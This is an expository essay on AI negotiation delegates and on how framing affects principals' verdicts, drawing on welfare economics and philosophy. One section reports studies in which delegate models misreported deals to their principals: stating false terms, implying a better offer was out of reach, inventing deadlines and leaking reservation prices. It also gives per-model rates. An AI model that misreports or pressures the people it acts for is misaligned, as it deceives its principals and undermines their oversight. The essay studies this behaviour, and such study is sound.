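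When asked which they would want in a future game, 44.0% of the players chose the Advisor, 19.3% the Delegate, 15.2% the Coach and 21.4% none of them.

Access to the Delegate raised the groups' earnings the most. Groups without AI in an earlier experiment had achieved 53.7% of the largest possible joint gain. Access to the Delegate added 8.4 percentage points, the Coach 2.6 and the Advisor 0.6. The Delegate's effect was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033), but not after a correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The evidence that people's preferences didn't match what earned them the most is therefore only suggestive, and it is a little weaker still because the comparison groups came from an earlier experiment.

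Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how players used the advice. In the Advisor games, accepted offers that used the AI created about 3.2 points of joint gain, compared with 2.7 for offers that players made on their own. But players often edited or ignored the suggestions. They also had only 60 seconds to propose a trade, and the model took more than ten of them, leaving little time to consider its advice.

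The players had little basis for judging the three kinds of help. They were deliberately not told that the model bargained better than people, and they could not see the best result their group could have reached. Part of the Delegate's benefit also went to other people, because even the offers that players made by hand created more joint gain in the Delegate games. A player comparing her own earnings across the three games would have seen only her share of that gain.

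Some of them may have known what they were giving up. One player who preferred the Advisor wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." Someone can accept a slightly worse deal to keep control and still endorse that choice on reflection, just as a house seller might accept a lower price to choose the moving date. The preference is a mistake only if the player would abandon it after learning how much worse the deal was, which the experiment did not test.

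### How often do delegates misreport?

In Anthropic's market, the delegates reported nothing to their principals. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared delegates that needed approval with delegates that did not, in 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. The games included selling a car, selling a bike, agreeing a contract rate and dividing camping supplies. In half of the runs, the delegate received a written description of what its principal wanted and closed the deal alone. In the other half, one side had a simulated principal, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who gave instructions, answered questions and had to consent to the final deal. This principal could not see the messages between the two delegates.

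Having a principal to talk to raised a side's payout by 13.7% on average. But in 13.0% of the runs with a principal, the delegate misreported the negotiation to its principal. In 3.3% it claimed to have done something it had not, and in 2.5% it pressed the principal with urgency that the game did not justify.

The rate of misreporting varied enormously between models.

| Model | Runs with misreporting to the principal | Change in payout from having a principal |
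|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0% | +19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.1% | +1.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 14.9% | +15.3% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.6% | +16.6% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 4.9% | +17.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.6% | +16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.9% | +13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.3% | +9.6% |

Haiku 4.5, the weaker delegate in Anthropic's market, accounts for much of the average misreporting rate. The other seven models misreported in about 8.3% of runs.

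Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the transcripts for misreporting. To check its judgments, one of the researchers labelled 229 turns from 20 negotiations by hand, and Sol's labels matched the researcher's far better than those of three alternative judges. But 20 negotiations is a small sample, and the check pooled six kinds of misbehaviour, so Sol's accuracy on misreporting alone is uncertain. The two models with the lowest misreporting rates also come from the same family as Sol, and it is unclear whether this affected the results.

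The correlation between misreporting and the principal's payout across runs was only 0.03, so a principal can't tell from the payout whether the report was true. Pan and colleagues describe the behaviour as a failure mode rather than a tactic for getting better deals. The correlation doesn't show whether a false report makes the principal more likely to accept the deal, which is what would matter to a delegate seeking approval.

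Much of the misbehaviour towards principals appears to arise when the delegate asks for consent. In a further test with four of the models, Pan and colleagues removed the consent step, so that the delegate could close the deal without asking. Misbehaviour towards the principal fell from 13.4% of runs to 4.3%, while payouts stayed about the same. Removing the step gives the delegate fewer chances to misdescribe the deal, but it also means the principal can't refuse it.

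Letting the principal read the delegates' messages to each other did not help. The rate was 13.9%, about the same as before. This rate measures what the delegates said, not how many false reports the principals caught.

### False terms and false comparisons

In one case that Pan and colleagues describe, delegates were dividing books, hats and a ball. The other side offered two hats, but the delegate told its principal that the offer was two hats and the ball, and the principal approved. The software then attached the actual terms to the final request for consent. By then the delegate had identified the mistake in its private reasoning, but it told the principal that the system was asking it to confirm a different deal. The principal refused, because the hats alone were worth six points and the hats with the ball were worth seven.

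In the other case, two sides were splitting $100. A principal told its delegate to offer $42 and to accept the other side's demand for $43 only if the other side refused. The delegate accepted $43 without offering $42. It then reported that the other side had "held firm at $43", and the principal consented.

The attached terms exposed the first error but could not expose the second. In the $100 negotiation, the delegate reported the price correctly but implied that $42 was out of reach, which made $43 look like the best price available. Only a dollar was at stake, but a car seller could be misled in the same way if her delegate told her truthfully that the price was $9,000 and falsely that the buyer had refused to go higher. She could check the price against the contract, but not the claim that the buyer had refused.

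Both cases are false statements, which a judge can check against the messages, but many of the comparisons that affect approval are true. Pan and colleagues' definition covers factual errors about an offer or the state of the talks, and the omission of an important alternative that is still available. It would apply if the car seller's delegate kept quiet about a second buyer at $9,200. It probably would not apply if the delegate reported that $9,000 was $1,000 above the seller's minimum and left out that it was $1,000 below her target, because a target is not an offer. All four truthful reports of the car sale, from the most to the least flattering, could pass as accurate.

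The transcripts contain comparisons of this kind. In the $100 negotiation, the other side's delegate had earlier described a standing offer of $41 as "a solid gain from the original $20 offer". That was true, but $41 was also $9 less than half the money. With this remark, the delegate invited the principal to judge the deal against a low opening offer.

A fuller example comes from a camping game in which two campers divided three packages each of food, water and firewood. One camper was offered two packages of firewood, two of food and one of water, worth 21 points to them. Their delegate recommended accepting, comparing the 21 points with the 5 they would get without a deal. It also told them that they had achieved their ideal of two to three packages of firewood, though two was the bottom of that range. The delegate then invented a two-minute deadline, the part that Pan and colleagues present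 as misbehaviour. The camper agreed to the deal.

The other camper's delegate reported the same split, which was worth 16 points to its principal. It wrote that 16 was above the 5-point alternative but below an acceptable minimum of 19, and leaned towards refusing. Its principal refused. One delegate put the favorable comparison first, the other stressed the shortfall, and each principal followed its delegate's recommendation. This is an illustration rather than an experiment, because the second camper was getting fewer points and both delegates gave advice as well as comparisons.

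Other tests of delegates have similar gaps. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, built 1,764 test scenarios around the duties that the law imposes on human agents, such as loyalty and confidentiality. Seventeen openly available models negotiated refunds, bills, deposits and sales in these scenarios. Of the agreements they reached, 48% broke at least one duty, and the rate ranged from 18% to 96% across models. Liu's measure of misreporting to the principal is narrower than Pan and colleagues'. It covers a delegate that asks the principal to approve an amount the other side has not offered, which Liu treats as a warning sign rather than a breach.

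A leaked minimum affects both the price and the comparison the principal makes. Depending on the model, the delegates disclosed the principal's reservation price in 2% to 80% of scenarios. In Liu's simulation, the other side responds to such a disclosure by offering exactly that price and refusing to move. A simple rule-based delegate captured 70% of the available gain on average, but its gain fell to zero when Liu added one sentence in which it revealed the limit.

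If the car seller's delegate let slip that she would take $8,000, a buyer of this kind would pay $8,000. The delegate could then correctly tell her that the price was within her limit, and she would not learn that she had lost $1,000 unless she compared the price with something else. Liu made the simulated buyers harsher than current AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. Even so, a principal who judges every deal by her minimum would have trouble noticing that her delegate had revealed it.

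Three of Pan and colleagues' games come from PrincipalBench, a loyalty test that Li and Shi published in 2026. According to Liu, its results indicate that better instructions and further training mostly replace one fault with another, so that models leak less but refuse more than they should.

### Language models in the principal's place

Recruiting human principals is expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead, as Pan and colleagues did. It is therefore important, when interpreting the results, to know whether the model would detect a worse deal.

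Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had language models play both buyer and seller of 161 items from an online classifieds site. The seller received no special instructions in one version and was told to open above its target price in another. Each pair of models bargained over every item twice in each version, for 322 negotiations per version. Afterwards the models answered a questionnaire designed for human negotiators, on a scale from 1 to 7.

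Takenami and colleagues scored the price with a utility that is 1 at the buyer's target price and 0 at a maximum price, which they set 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. The table gives the buyers' results, with the price rise calculated from the change in utility.

| Buyer model | Utility, ordinary opening | Utility, high opening | Price rise, as share of the gap between the two targets | Satisfaction with outcome, ordinary opening | Satisfaction with outcome, high opening |
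|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | 26% | 4.96 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | 38% | 4.37 | 4.33 |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 | −0.21 | 44% | 5.10 | 5.15 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.02 | −0.39 | 29% | 4.30 | 4.27 |

All four buyers paid substantially more after a high opening offer, but their satisfaction with the outcome changed by no more than 0.05 points. GPT-4o and Llama 3 rated the worse deals slightly higher.

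In one pair of negotiations over an apartment, the buyer wanted to pay $1,530 and the seller wanted $2,550. When the seller made an ordinary opening offer of $2,550, the two models settled on $2,150. When the seller opened at $2,750, they settled on $2,450, and the buyer seemed happier with the process and the relationship despite paying $300 more. Takenami and colleagues suggest that buyers are pleased to have talked the seller down from a high price, which is the contrast effect that people show with opening offers. That explanation fits this case poorly, because the seller came down by $400 from the ordinary opening and by only $300 from the high one.

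Novemsky and Schweitzer's truck negotiations showed that price and satisfaction can be weakly linked in people too. But people can resent aggressive offers, whereas GPT-4o's rating of its relationship with the seller rose slightly, from 4.91 to 4.99, after an inflated opening offer. Models that have learned to be agreeable may not penalize tactics that would annoy a person.

A researcher using these models to rate delegates would have trouble telling good ones from bad ones. A delegate that let the price move a quarter of the way from its principal's target towards the seller's would score almost the same as one that had not.

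Takenami and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before answering. They compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, and QwQ with Qwen2.5, the model QwQ is based on. The table shows how much utility each buyer lost to a high opening offer, with and without a warning that the seller was using it as a tactic.

| Buyer model | Loss without a warning | Loss with a warning |
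|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Reasoning did not protect o1 from the influence of the opening offer until it was warned about the tactic. QwQ resisted better with or without a warning, and lost nothing to the tactic when warned. The o1 buyers also paid less than the GPT-4o buyers in every version, so they bargained better even where the opening offer influenced them just as much.

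A reasoning model that resists anchors better would be a better buyer, but it might be a worse stand-in for a human buyer. If people are more susceptible than the model, a test with simulated principals would understate how much an anchor or a comparison affects them. However, these results are about prices, and a model could resist a high opening offer and still give the same polite ratings afterwards. The models in these results date from around 2024, several generations before those that Pan and colleagues tested, so newer ones may behave differently.

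Giving the stand-ins different personalities may not make them more lifelike. Takenami and colleagues gave each model a random personality described by five traits, such as agreeableness. None of the traits correlated with how much the opening offer influenced the buyer. Studies of people disagree on whether personality affects anchoring, but a researcher could not rely on such descriptions to reproduce the mix of clients that an estate agent or lawyer meets.

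The results can also depend on which model plays the principal. When Pan and colleagues repeated two of their games with different models in that role, payouts in the $100 game rose by 24.9% with GPT-5.6 Terra but only 10.8% with Claude Sonnet 5. The delegates' rate of misreporting varied less, at 13.0% of runs with GPT-5.6 Terra and 15.5% with Claude Sonnet 5.

The simulated principal's instructions are a bigger obstacle to drawing conclusions about people. They said that missing a soft target is not by itself a good reason to refuse a deal. This is sensible advice, but it rules out one of the most common human reactions to a disappointing price. Models do not always follow such advice, either. The model playing the camper who turned down 16 points decided in its private reasoning to consent, then refused.

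Liu avoided this unpredictability by giving the principal fixed rules. It approves any offer that meets its current reservation price, however the delegate describes the offer, which makes breaches of authority easy to detect. Such a principal would accept $8,000 for the car as readily as $9,000.

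## Which frame, if any, shows the principal's true verdict?

A human principal may be less predictable than Liu's simulated one, which follows fixed rules. Suppose the buyer has offered $9,000 for the car and the owner must approve the sale. She approves it when her delegate compares the price with her $8,000 minimum, but rejects the same offer when the delegate compares it with her $10,000 target.

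Economists and philosophers disagree about which verdict, if either, a delegate should treat as the owner's true verdict, and they have defended at least six answers. The disagreement arises only when the comparison tells the owner nothing new, because changing her mind after learning a fact is not inconsistent.

### When a comparison carries information

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Bernheim and Rangel divide a choice into two parts. The first is the set of options, as the person knows them from the information she has. The second is what they call an ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that may affect her choice but has no bearing on which option is better for her, such as how the options are presented or an anchor she has just seen.

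To tell the two apart, they suggest imagining that somebody else chooses for her. If the options are a red car and a green car, the colours stay the same whoever chooses. The number she happened to see just before deciding is part of her own act of choosing, so it is absent when another person decides.

The price of similar cars can affect the options themselves. Suppose the owner could turn down the $9,000, spend $150 to advertise again, and then sell for either $9,400 or $8,600. If she thinks the chance of the higher price is 40%, advertising again is worth $8,770 on average after the $150 cost, so she should accept $9,000. If she then learns that most similar cars sell for $9,400 and raises the chance to 75%, advertising again is worth $9,050 and she should refuse. She should refuse whenever she puts the chance above about 69%.

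Her minimum and her target work differently, because she gave both figures to the delegate herself. Repeating either one does not change what any buyer would pay, but it can still change her answer, as it did for the sellers in Schaerer and colleagues' experiments. The buyer's first offer of $7,500 is some evidence of how well the delegate bargained, which matters if she needs a delegate again, but little evidence of whether anyone would pay more than $9,000.

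A principal can also learn something from a familiar figure by asking why the delegate chose it. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie pointed out in 2006 that two logically equivalent descriptions can still convey different information, because speakers do not choose their words at random. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was recently full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that it was full before.

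Suppose the car owner thinks a weak market and a strong one are equally likely. Suppose also that candid delegates mention the client's minimum in 80% of sales in a weak market and 20% in a strong one. If a candid delegate mentions her minimum, she should raise her estimate of the chance that the market is weak from 50% to 80%. But if her delegate always mentions the minimum because clients like to hear it, the report is no evidence about the market and she should stay at 50%. If she mistakes this delegate for a candid one, she will move to 80% without evidence, even though the delegate's statement about her minimum is true.

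### Removing the comparison

On one view, only outcome utility counts. After the sale the owner will have $9,000 and no car, whichever figure her delegate mentioned, and her disappointment at missing the target doesn't change what the money can buy. To find out whether the deal is good for her, a delegate should work out what she would have chosen without the comparison. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this approach preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, and note that many prominent behavioural economists have advocated it.

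In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker developed a method for professionals who choose on a client's behalf. The professional asks the client to make some choices, uses prospect theory to estimate how much tendencies such as loss aversion shifted them, and corrects for the shift.

The same can be done for the car. Suppose there is no other buyer, so the alternative to selling is keeping a car that is worth $8,000 to the owner. With her target in mind, each dollar of shortfall costs her an extra 1.5 points, while a gain adds nothing and keeping the car brings no disappointment. Selling at a price P below the target is then worth

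P − 1.5 × (10,000 − P)

This reaches 8,000 only at a price of $9,200. At $9,000 it comes to 7,500, so she refuses, but a delegate who removes the second term concludes that she would be $1,000 better off selling.

It is hard to say what mistake the owner made, though. Infante and colleagues raise this problem for the 2001 method, which shows that clients choose as if they had the probabilities wrong, even though they have just read them and could repeat them correctly. Likewise, the car owner knows how much $9,000 is, and her arithmetic is correct. She dislikes falling short of her target.

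It is also unclear what verdict remains once the comparison is removed. Infante and colleagues agree that already owning a mug, rather than having the option of one, is a poor reason to more than double its value, as sellers did in the mug experiment. But this does not show whether the sellers' $7.12 was too high or the choosers' $3.12 too low. The owner's $8,000 has the same problem, since a differently worded question might have produced $7,000.

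Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, customers presumably want to pay less, so those who pick a more expensive tariff have made a mistake by their own standards. Similarly, if two offers for a car differ only in price, an owner who prefers the $9,000 sale to the $9,400 one because of a flattering report has made a mistake. But selling a car and keeping it can't be ranked in this way.

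Infante and colleagues would also let a professional adjust a client's conflicting answers to fit a usable model, provided nobody claims that the result is what the client really wanted all along. On that basis, the delegate could use $8,000 as a working limit but could not tell the owner that her refusal was an error.

### Counting the feeling

The contrary view is that the pleasure or pain of the comparison is part of how well the owner does. In 1997, Kahneman, Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished decision utility, the weight a person gives to an outcome when choosing, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain the outcome brings. They proposed measuring an experience by adding up how good or bad each moment of it feels. A month of annoyance about a car is unpleasant even if the owner had no good reason to be annoyed.

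On this measure, it matters how long the feeling lasts. Suppose the owner sells for $9,000 and would pay $20 to be rid of her disappointment on the first day, and that the disappointment halves every week. The daily amounts add up to about $210, so the sale is worth roughly $8,790 to her. Keeping the car is worth $8,000, so she should sell even if her feelings count. Refusing would be right only if the disappointment cost her more than $1,000, for example because it stayed at $20 a day for more than 50 days.

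The experiments on negotiators' satisfaction mostly collected ratings soon after the deal, so they cannot show how quickly such feelings fade. Asking the owner a month later is also a problem, because the question reminds the owner of the sale. Infante and colleagues point to research on "focusing illusions", in which people's ratings of their whole lives depend on the part of life they are thinking about. Bernheim, writing separately from Rangel, also sees serious conceptual difficulties in treating welfare as measured well-being.

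### Where the two views lead to different advice

Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, work out when it matters whether gain-loss utility counts toward welfare. They write a person's welfare as the ordinary value of what she gets plus π times her gain-loss utility, the value she places on how it compares with her reference point. They set π to 0 if gain-loss utility reflects a bias and to 1 if it reflects a genuine preference. They then calculate how welfare changes when the reference point or a price changes.

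The car owner's case illustrates the results, with the same 1.5 points per dollar of shortfall and an offer of $9,000. In the last row, she must pay $700 under her contract with the delegate if she withdraws the car from sale.

| Situation | What she does | Welfare if the comparison is a bias | Welfare if it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference point of $10,000 | keeps the car | 8,000 | 8,000 |
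| Reference point lowered to $9,000 | sells | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Reference point of $10,000, with a $700 withdrawal charge | sells | 9,000 | 7,500 |

If her disappointment is a bias, a lower reference point stops it from blocking a good sale, and if it is a genuine preference, she can sell without the pain. Reck and Seibold show that a lower reference point never reduces welfare in the simplest models of loss aversion, whether or not loss aversion is a bias. In these models, people feel losses in only one thing, such as money, and there is no diminishing sensitivity.

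The withdrawal charge pushes her into a sale that leaves her 1,000 points better off than keeping the car on one view, and 500 points worse off on the other. A delegate who adds such a charge "for the client's own good" is assuming that her reluctance is a mistake.

Reck and Seibold's real-world case is retirement in Germany. Many workers retire exactly at the official normal retirement age, which financial incentives cannot explain, so the age seems to act as a reference point. In the simple model, raising that age by a year improved welfare under both judgements, but the benefit of paying people more to retire later depended heavily on which judgement was right.

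The two views also differ on the value of a flattering report written after the sale. If the comparison is a bias, the report is worth nothing to the owner, since it can no longer change what she does. If the comparison is a genuine preference, a report that made her forget her target would be worth 1,500 points to her, as much as another $1,500 in cash.

Taken literally, the simple model implies that governments should set the normal retirement age as high as possible, and that a delegate should persuade the owner to expect almost nothing for her car. Reck and Seibold give reasons not to go that far. People may measure losses along more than one dimension, and they may not believe an extreme figure. The model also treats the offer of $9,000 as fixed, although a principal with low hopes tends to get a lower price.

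### Counting only verdicts that hold in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel treat an option as unambiguously better for a person than an alternative if, in every frame that counts, she never chooses the alternative when both are available. This lets them avoid judging whether a comparison is a mistake.

The car owner accepts $8,000 or more with her minimum in mind, and $9,200 or more with her target in mind. In either frame, she would sell for $9,500 and keep the car if offered $7,800. At $9,000, she would sell with her minimum in mind but keep the car with her target in mind. Neither choice is then an improvement on the other, so the delegate cannot justify selling or keeping by appealing to her choices.

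This approach is attractive because it never overrules something the person would choose. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule settles more comparisons than any other rule with this property. They also prove that unambiguous improvements cannot form a cycle, so a delegate who exchanges one deal for another only when the owner would prefer the new one in every frame will never bring her back to the deal she started with.

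The drawback is that it gives no answer in cases like this one, where one is most needed. Each extra frame can widen the range of undecided prices but never narrow it. If some description of the sale would make the owner refuse even $9,500, that price becomes undecided too. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the range can become very large when choices conflict badly.

They propose to narrow it by ignoring choices that people make without understanding their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain, who sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, though nobody should infer that they want to walk in front of a car. Similarly, a delegate could disregard the owner's approval of $9,000 if the owner had not noticed that a $600 fee would come out of it. But an owner who understood both reports and still gave two answers remains undecided.

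Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, apply a similar idea to groups, using a method that works even if each person makes only one choice. Suppose a firm that sells cars for its clients sends each client a report on an offer. The report compares the offer with the client's limit for a random half of the clients and with the client's target for the rest. Of the clients who read about the limit, 78% approve, compared with 52% of those who read about the target.

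Assume that nobody would approve only under the harsher report, the one about the target. Then everyone who approves when the report mentions the target would also approve when it mentions the limit, so 52% of clients approve in both frames. Everyone who rejects the offer when the report mentions the limit would also reject it when it mentions the target, so 22% reject in both. The remaining 26% follow the frame. Among the clients whose verdict does not depend on the frame, the share who approve is

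52 ÷ (52 + 22) = 70%

The firm learns this even though no client saw both reports. Averaging the two approval rates would give 65%, which is too low because clients who follow the frame are split evenly between the reports and pull the average towards one half.

The calculation depends on four assumptions. First, clients must be assigned their reports at random, which the firm can arrange. Second, the report must not change what clients would prefer, though it might if they took a mention of their limit as a sign of a weak market. Third, a verdict that is the same in both frames must be the client's real preference. This would fail if both groups overvalued their cars because they remembered what they had paid, since neither report would correct the error. Fourth, no client would approve only under the harsher report.

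A few clients might do so, for instance because they distrust a delegate who reminds them of their minimum. The table shows how the results change as the share of such clients rises to 22%, the highest consistent with the two approval rates.

| Approve only under the harsher report | Approve in both frames | Reject in both frames | Approve only when compared with limit | Approval among consistent clients | Possible approval among all clients |
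|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52% | 22% | 26% | 70% | 52% to 78% |
| 10% | 42% | 12% | 36% | 78% | 42% to 88% |
| 22% | 30% | 0% | 48% | 100% | 30% to 100% |

Thus 70% is a lower limit for consistent clients, but approval among all clients could be as low as 30%. Goldin and Reck point out that a majority can approve in each frame even though most people would be better off refusing.

The last column is so wide because the method does not show what clients who follow the frame want. The firm could conclude that 70% of all clients want the deal only by assuming that whether a report sways a client is unrelated to whether the deal is good for that client. Goldin and Reck think this assumption is likely to fail in many settings, since people may consider a choice more carefully when more is at stake. If clients who should sell stand to gain thousands of dollars, while those who should refuse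 stand to lose only about a hundred, the first group will approve whatever the report mentions. Many in the second group will follow the report's frame, and 70% will be too high. In Goldin and Reck's own data on company pensions, the error would go the other way, because employees whose enrolment depended on the default option were more likely to prefer enrolling.

The firm can improve its estimate if it knows something about its clients. Suppose half of them trade cars regularly and half are selling for the first time. Among the traders, 60% approve when the deal is compared with the limit and 50% when it is compared with the target, so 50 ÷ 90, or 56%, of the consistent traders approve. Among the first-time sellers the rates are 96% and 54%, so 54 ÷ 58, or 93%, of the consistent ones approve. The overall rates are still 78% and 52%. Averaging the two groups' figures gives 74%, which accounts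 for first-time sellers being more likely to follow the frame. The firm still has to assume that, within each group, clients who follow the frame have the same true approval rate as those who don't.

### The verdict after reflection

The owner could also consider all the frames and decide again. Endorsement is a verdict of this kind. The best argument for it is that the owner corrects her own reactions, so nobody else has to decide which of them are mistakes.

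Infante and colleagues recount that the statistician Leonard Savage went through this process in the 1950s. In Maurice Allais's puzzle, most people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Savage made both choices and was then disturbed to find that together they violated his own theory of rational choice.

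He redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. In each pair of gambles, tickets 12 to 100 paid the same whichever gamble he chose, so he could ignore them. The other 11 tickets gave him the same choice both times, between $500,000 for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the certain $500,000, so he changed his answer to the second problem and felt that he had corrected an error.

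The buyer pays $9,000 in both reports, so the car owner could similarly ignore the other figures and ask whether she would rather have the car or the money. If she decides her target was only a hope, she will accept.

Infante and colleagues reply that Savage added a third choice to two that already conflicted, found that he trusted it most, and let it decide. There was nothing wrong with that, but it did not show which answer was right, and a different line of thought might have led him to another one. The car owner's verdict may likewise depend on which question she asks first. Asking whether she would rather have the car or the money puts her in the position of the mug experiment's choosers, which favours selling. If she had first asked what she would regret, she might have refused.

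Bernheim and Rangel object more generally that asking the owner which of her two verdicts should count gives her another choice, which has its own frame. To show that this choice has more authority than the others, she would need to make yet another, and so on without end. Her later choices might also contradict one another.

On reflection, the owner may still find that she misread something, or that a figure that influenced her gives her no reason to refuse. If she has seen her minimum, her target and the market price side by side, her verdict cannot depend on the delegate having hidden one of them. Her endorsement is therefore better evidence of her true verdict than her reaction to a single comparison. Experiments are needed to find out whether people who see several frames do settle on one verdict.

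### No hidden preference

Infante and colleagues doubt that people always have an underlying preference that reflection could uncover. They imagine Joe, who picks cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is there instead. They then imagine SuperReasoner, a version of Joe with unlimited attention, information, reasoning power and self-control. He has the same feelings as Joe, and he knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts do not determine which is better, he can follow his inclination towards whichever is at the front without making a reasoning error.

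They argue that preference purification assumes both that a perfectly rational person is trapped inside a psychological shell and that an economist could discover that person's real wishes by correcting for the shell. They see no psychological evidence for such a person. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic have similarly argued that people often construct a preference while answering a question instead of recalling one they already had.

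If this is right, there may be no fact about whether the car owner prefers $9,000 to her car. She would certainly take $9,500 and refuse $7,800. Between her two limits, a perfect reasoner with her feelings could accept or refuse. Neither the report about her minimum nor the one about her target reveals what she thinks, and the delegate who chooses the comparison helps produce her verdict.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification against this attack. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. He argues that purification needs only structural rationality, so it does not depend on there being a rational agent inside each person. On this account, the owner's two answers could fail to fit together even if she has no settled answer underneath. Even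 if she ought to have one limit, though, structural rationality does not tell her whether it should be $8,000 or $9,200.

If a principal has no underlying preference about a deal, it is harder to say what is wrong with a flattering report. Infante and colleagues suggest thinking of citizens as principals and public officials as their agents. Citizens who know that their choices depend on context might still want their agents to respect those choices. Sugden has proposed judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people, not by whether people's choices satisfy an underlying preference. By that standard, the delegate would wrong the owner by pressing her to sign before she could change her mind, or by hiding a second buyer. Mentioning her minimum would be less serious, as long as she could still refuse the deal.

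### Two valuations of one thing

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued in his 2020 book *Frame It Again* that it can be rational to value something differently under different frames, even while knowing it is the same thing. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Each description brings out real reasons, and Bermúdez argues that a person who sees both need not be confused.

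Joe's choices look inconsistent only if "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" are the same thing. Infante and colleagues draw here on the economist Michael Bacharach, who held that for decision theory "there are no unproblematically given 'same things'", because theorists decide which differences to ignore.

Bermúdez defends only some framing effects, and his argument fits the delegate's two reports badly. Reminding the owner of her target gives her no reason that she would overlook if the delegate mentioned her minimum instead. Both figures are in dollars, so she can put them on one scale and see that the price lies halfway between them.

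The argument fits better if the car used to belong to her father. Accepting the offer then means both selling a car she no longer drives and parting with something he left her. She might take $8,000 under the first description and want $9,500 under the second. She hesitates at $9,000 because both descriptions are true, not because anyone has tricked her.

The main objection is that she still has to give the buyer one answer. A critic can say that a rational person should weigh both reasons together, and that once she has, the descriptions should no longer matter. Bermúdez's defenders can reply that there may be no neutral description of the sale in which to weigh them. Even so, the delegate has learned from the conflict that the $8,000 limit was her answer to a question about a used car, and should not accept $9,000 based on that limit before asking her about her father's car.

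## Do people reach one verdict when they see the same deal in several frames?

Reflection can reveal a principal's verdict only if people settle the conflict between their answers once they notice it. The closest tests use gambles, medical choices and investments rather than negotiated deals, but participants face the same problem as the car owner. They answer one way under one description and another way under an equivalent one, and then see both.

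### Both frames on one page

The simplest test adds a third group to the experiment on lives saved and lives lost. Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker and Amos Tversky in 1988, and James Druckman in 2001, described the outcomes to this group both ways at once. In both studies, the share of the third group that chose the risky option fell between the shares in the other two groups.

Druckman treated the third group's answers as preferences free of any frame. McNeil and her colleagues were more guarded, saying only that the double description may help because it draws attention to the outcome's good and bad sides. Their caution seems right, because each person answered only once. Suppose the firm selling cars for its clients showed a third group both figures, and 65% approved, halfway between the earlier 78% and 52%. The clients whom the frame sways may have weighed both figures and reached firm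 views, or they may have gone with whichever figure caught their eye. Either would produce 65% if half of those clients approved.

Knowing both figures is not enough to make people reach one verdict, either. The sellers in Schaerer and colleagues' experiments knew both, and a single question still swayed them.

### Retirement plans drawn in seven ways

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, showed people their own conflicting answers. They asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement. In one version, a 35-year-old could take a safe plan paying $100,000 a year from age 65, or take a risk with an even chance of going well or badly. If she took the risk, she chose again at 50. After good luck, she could have $150,000 a year for certain or an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. After bad luck, she could have $72,000 for certain or an even chance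 of $108,000 or $52,000.

The students made 37 choices about such plans in seven frames. One frame showed the two rounds of luck in sequence, and another combined them into a single lottery. In both frames, a plan to play safe after good luck and take the risk after bad luck gives a 50% chance of $150,000, a 25% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. But when students compared this plan with a plan to take the risk both times, 25% chose a given plan in one frame and 43% chose it in the other.

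The researchers then put each student's conflicting choices on one screen and asked whether the two situations were different enough to justify different answers. Students could change one choice, both or neither. The researchers also included pairs of choices that already agreed, to see how often people change an answer merely because someone asks about it. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the whole procedure. The figures below are for those 237.

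Students removed the conflict in 46.0% of cases. When a pair already agreed, students broke the agreement only 1.9% of the time. The table shows how many of the possible conflicts occurred at each point.

| Type of conflict | First session, start | First session, end | Second session, start | Second session, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six types | 22.4% | 11.0% | 15.1% | 8.4% |
| Two-stage drawing and single lottery | 26.1% | 10.4% | 18.3% | 8.9% |
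| With and without a first choice between the safe and risky plans | 13.9% | 17.2% | 11.8% | 14.2% |

The students lost more than a third of the first session's progress in the weeks between the sessions. By the end of the second session, about two thirds of them still had at least one conflict, although 54% had at most one out of a possible 19.

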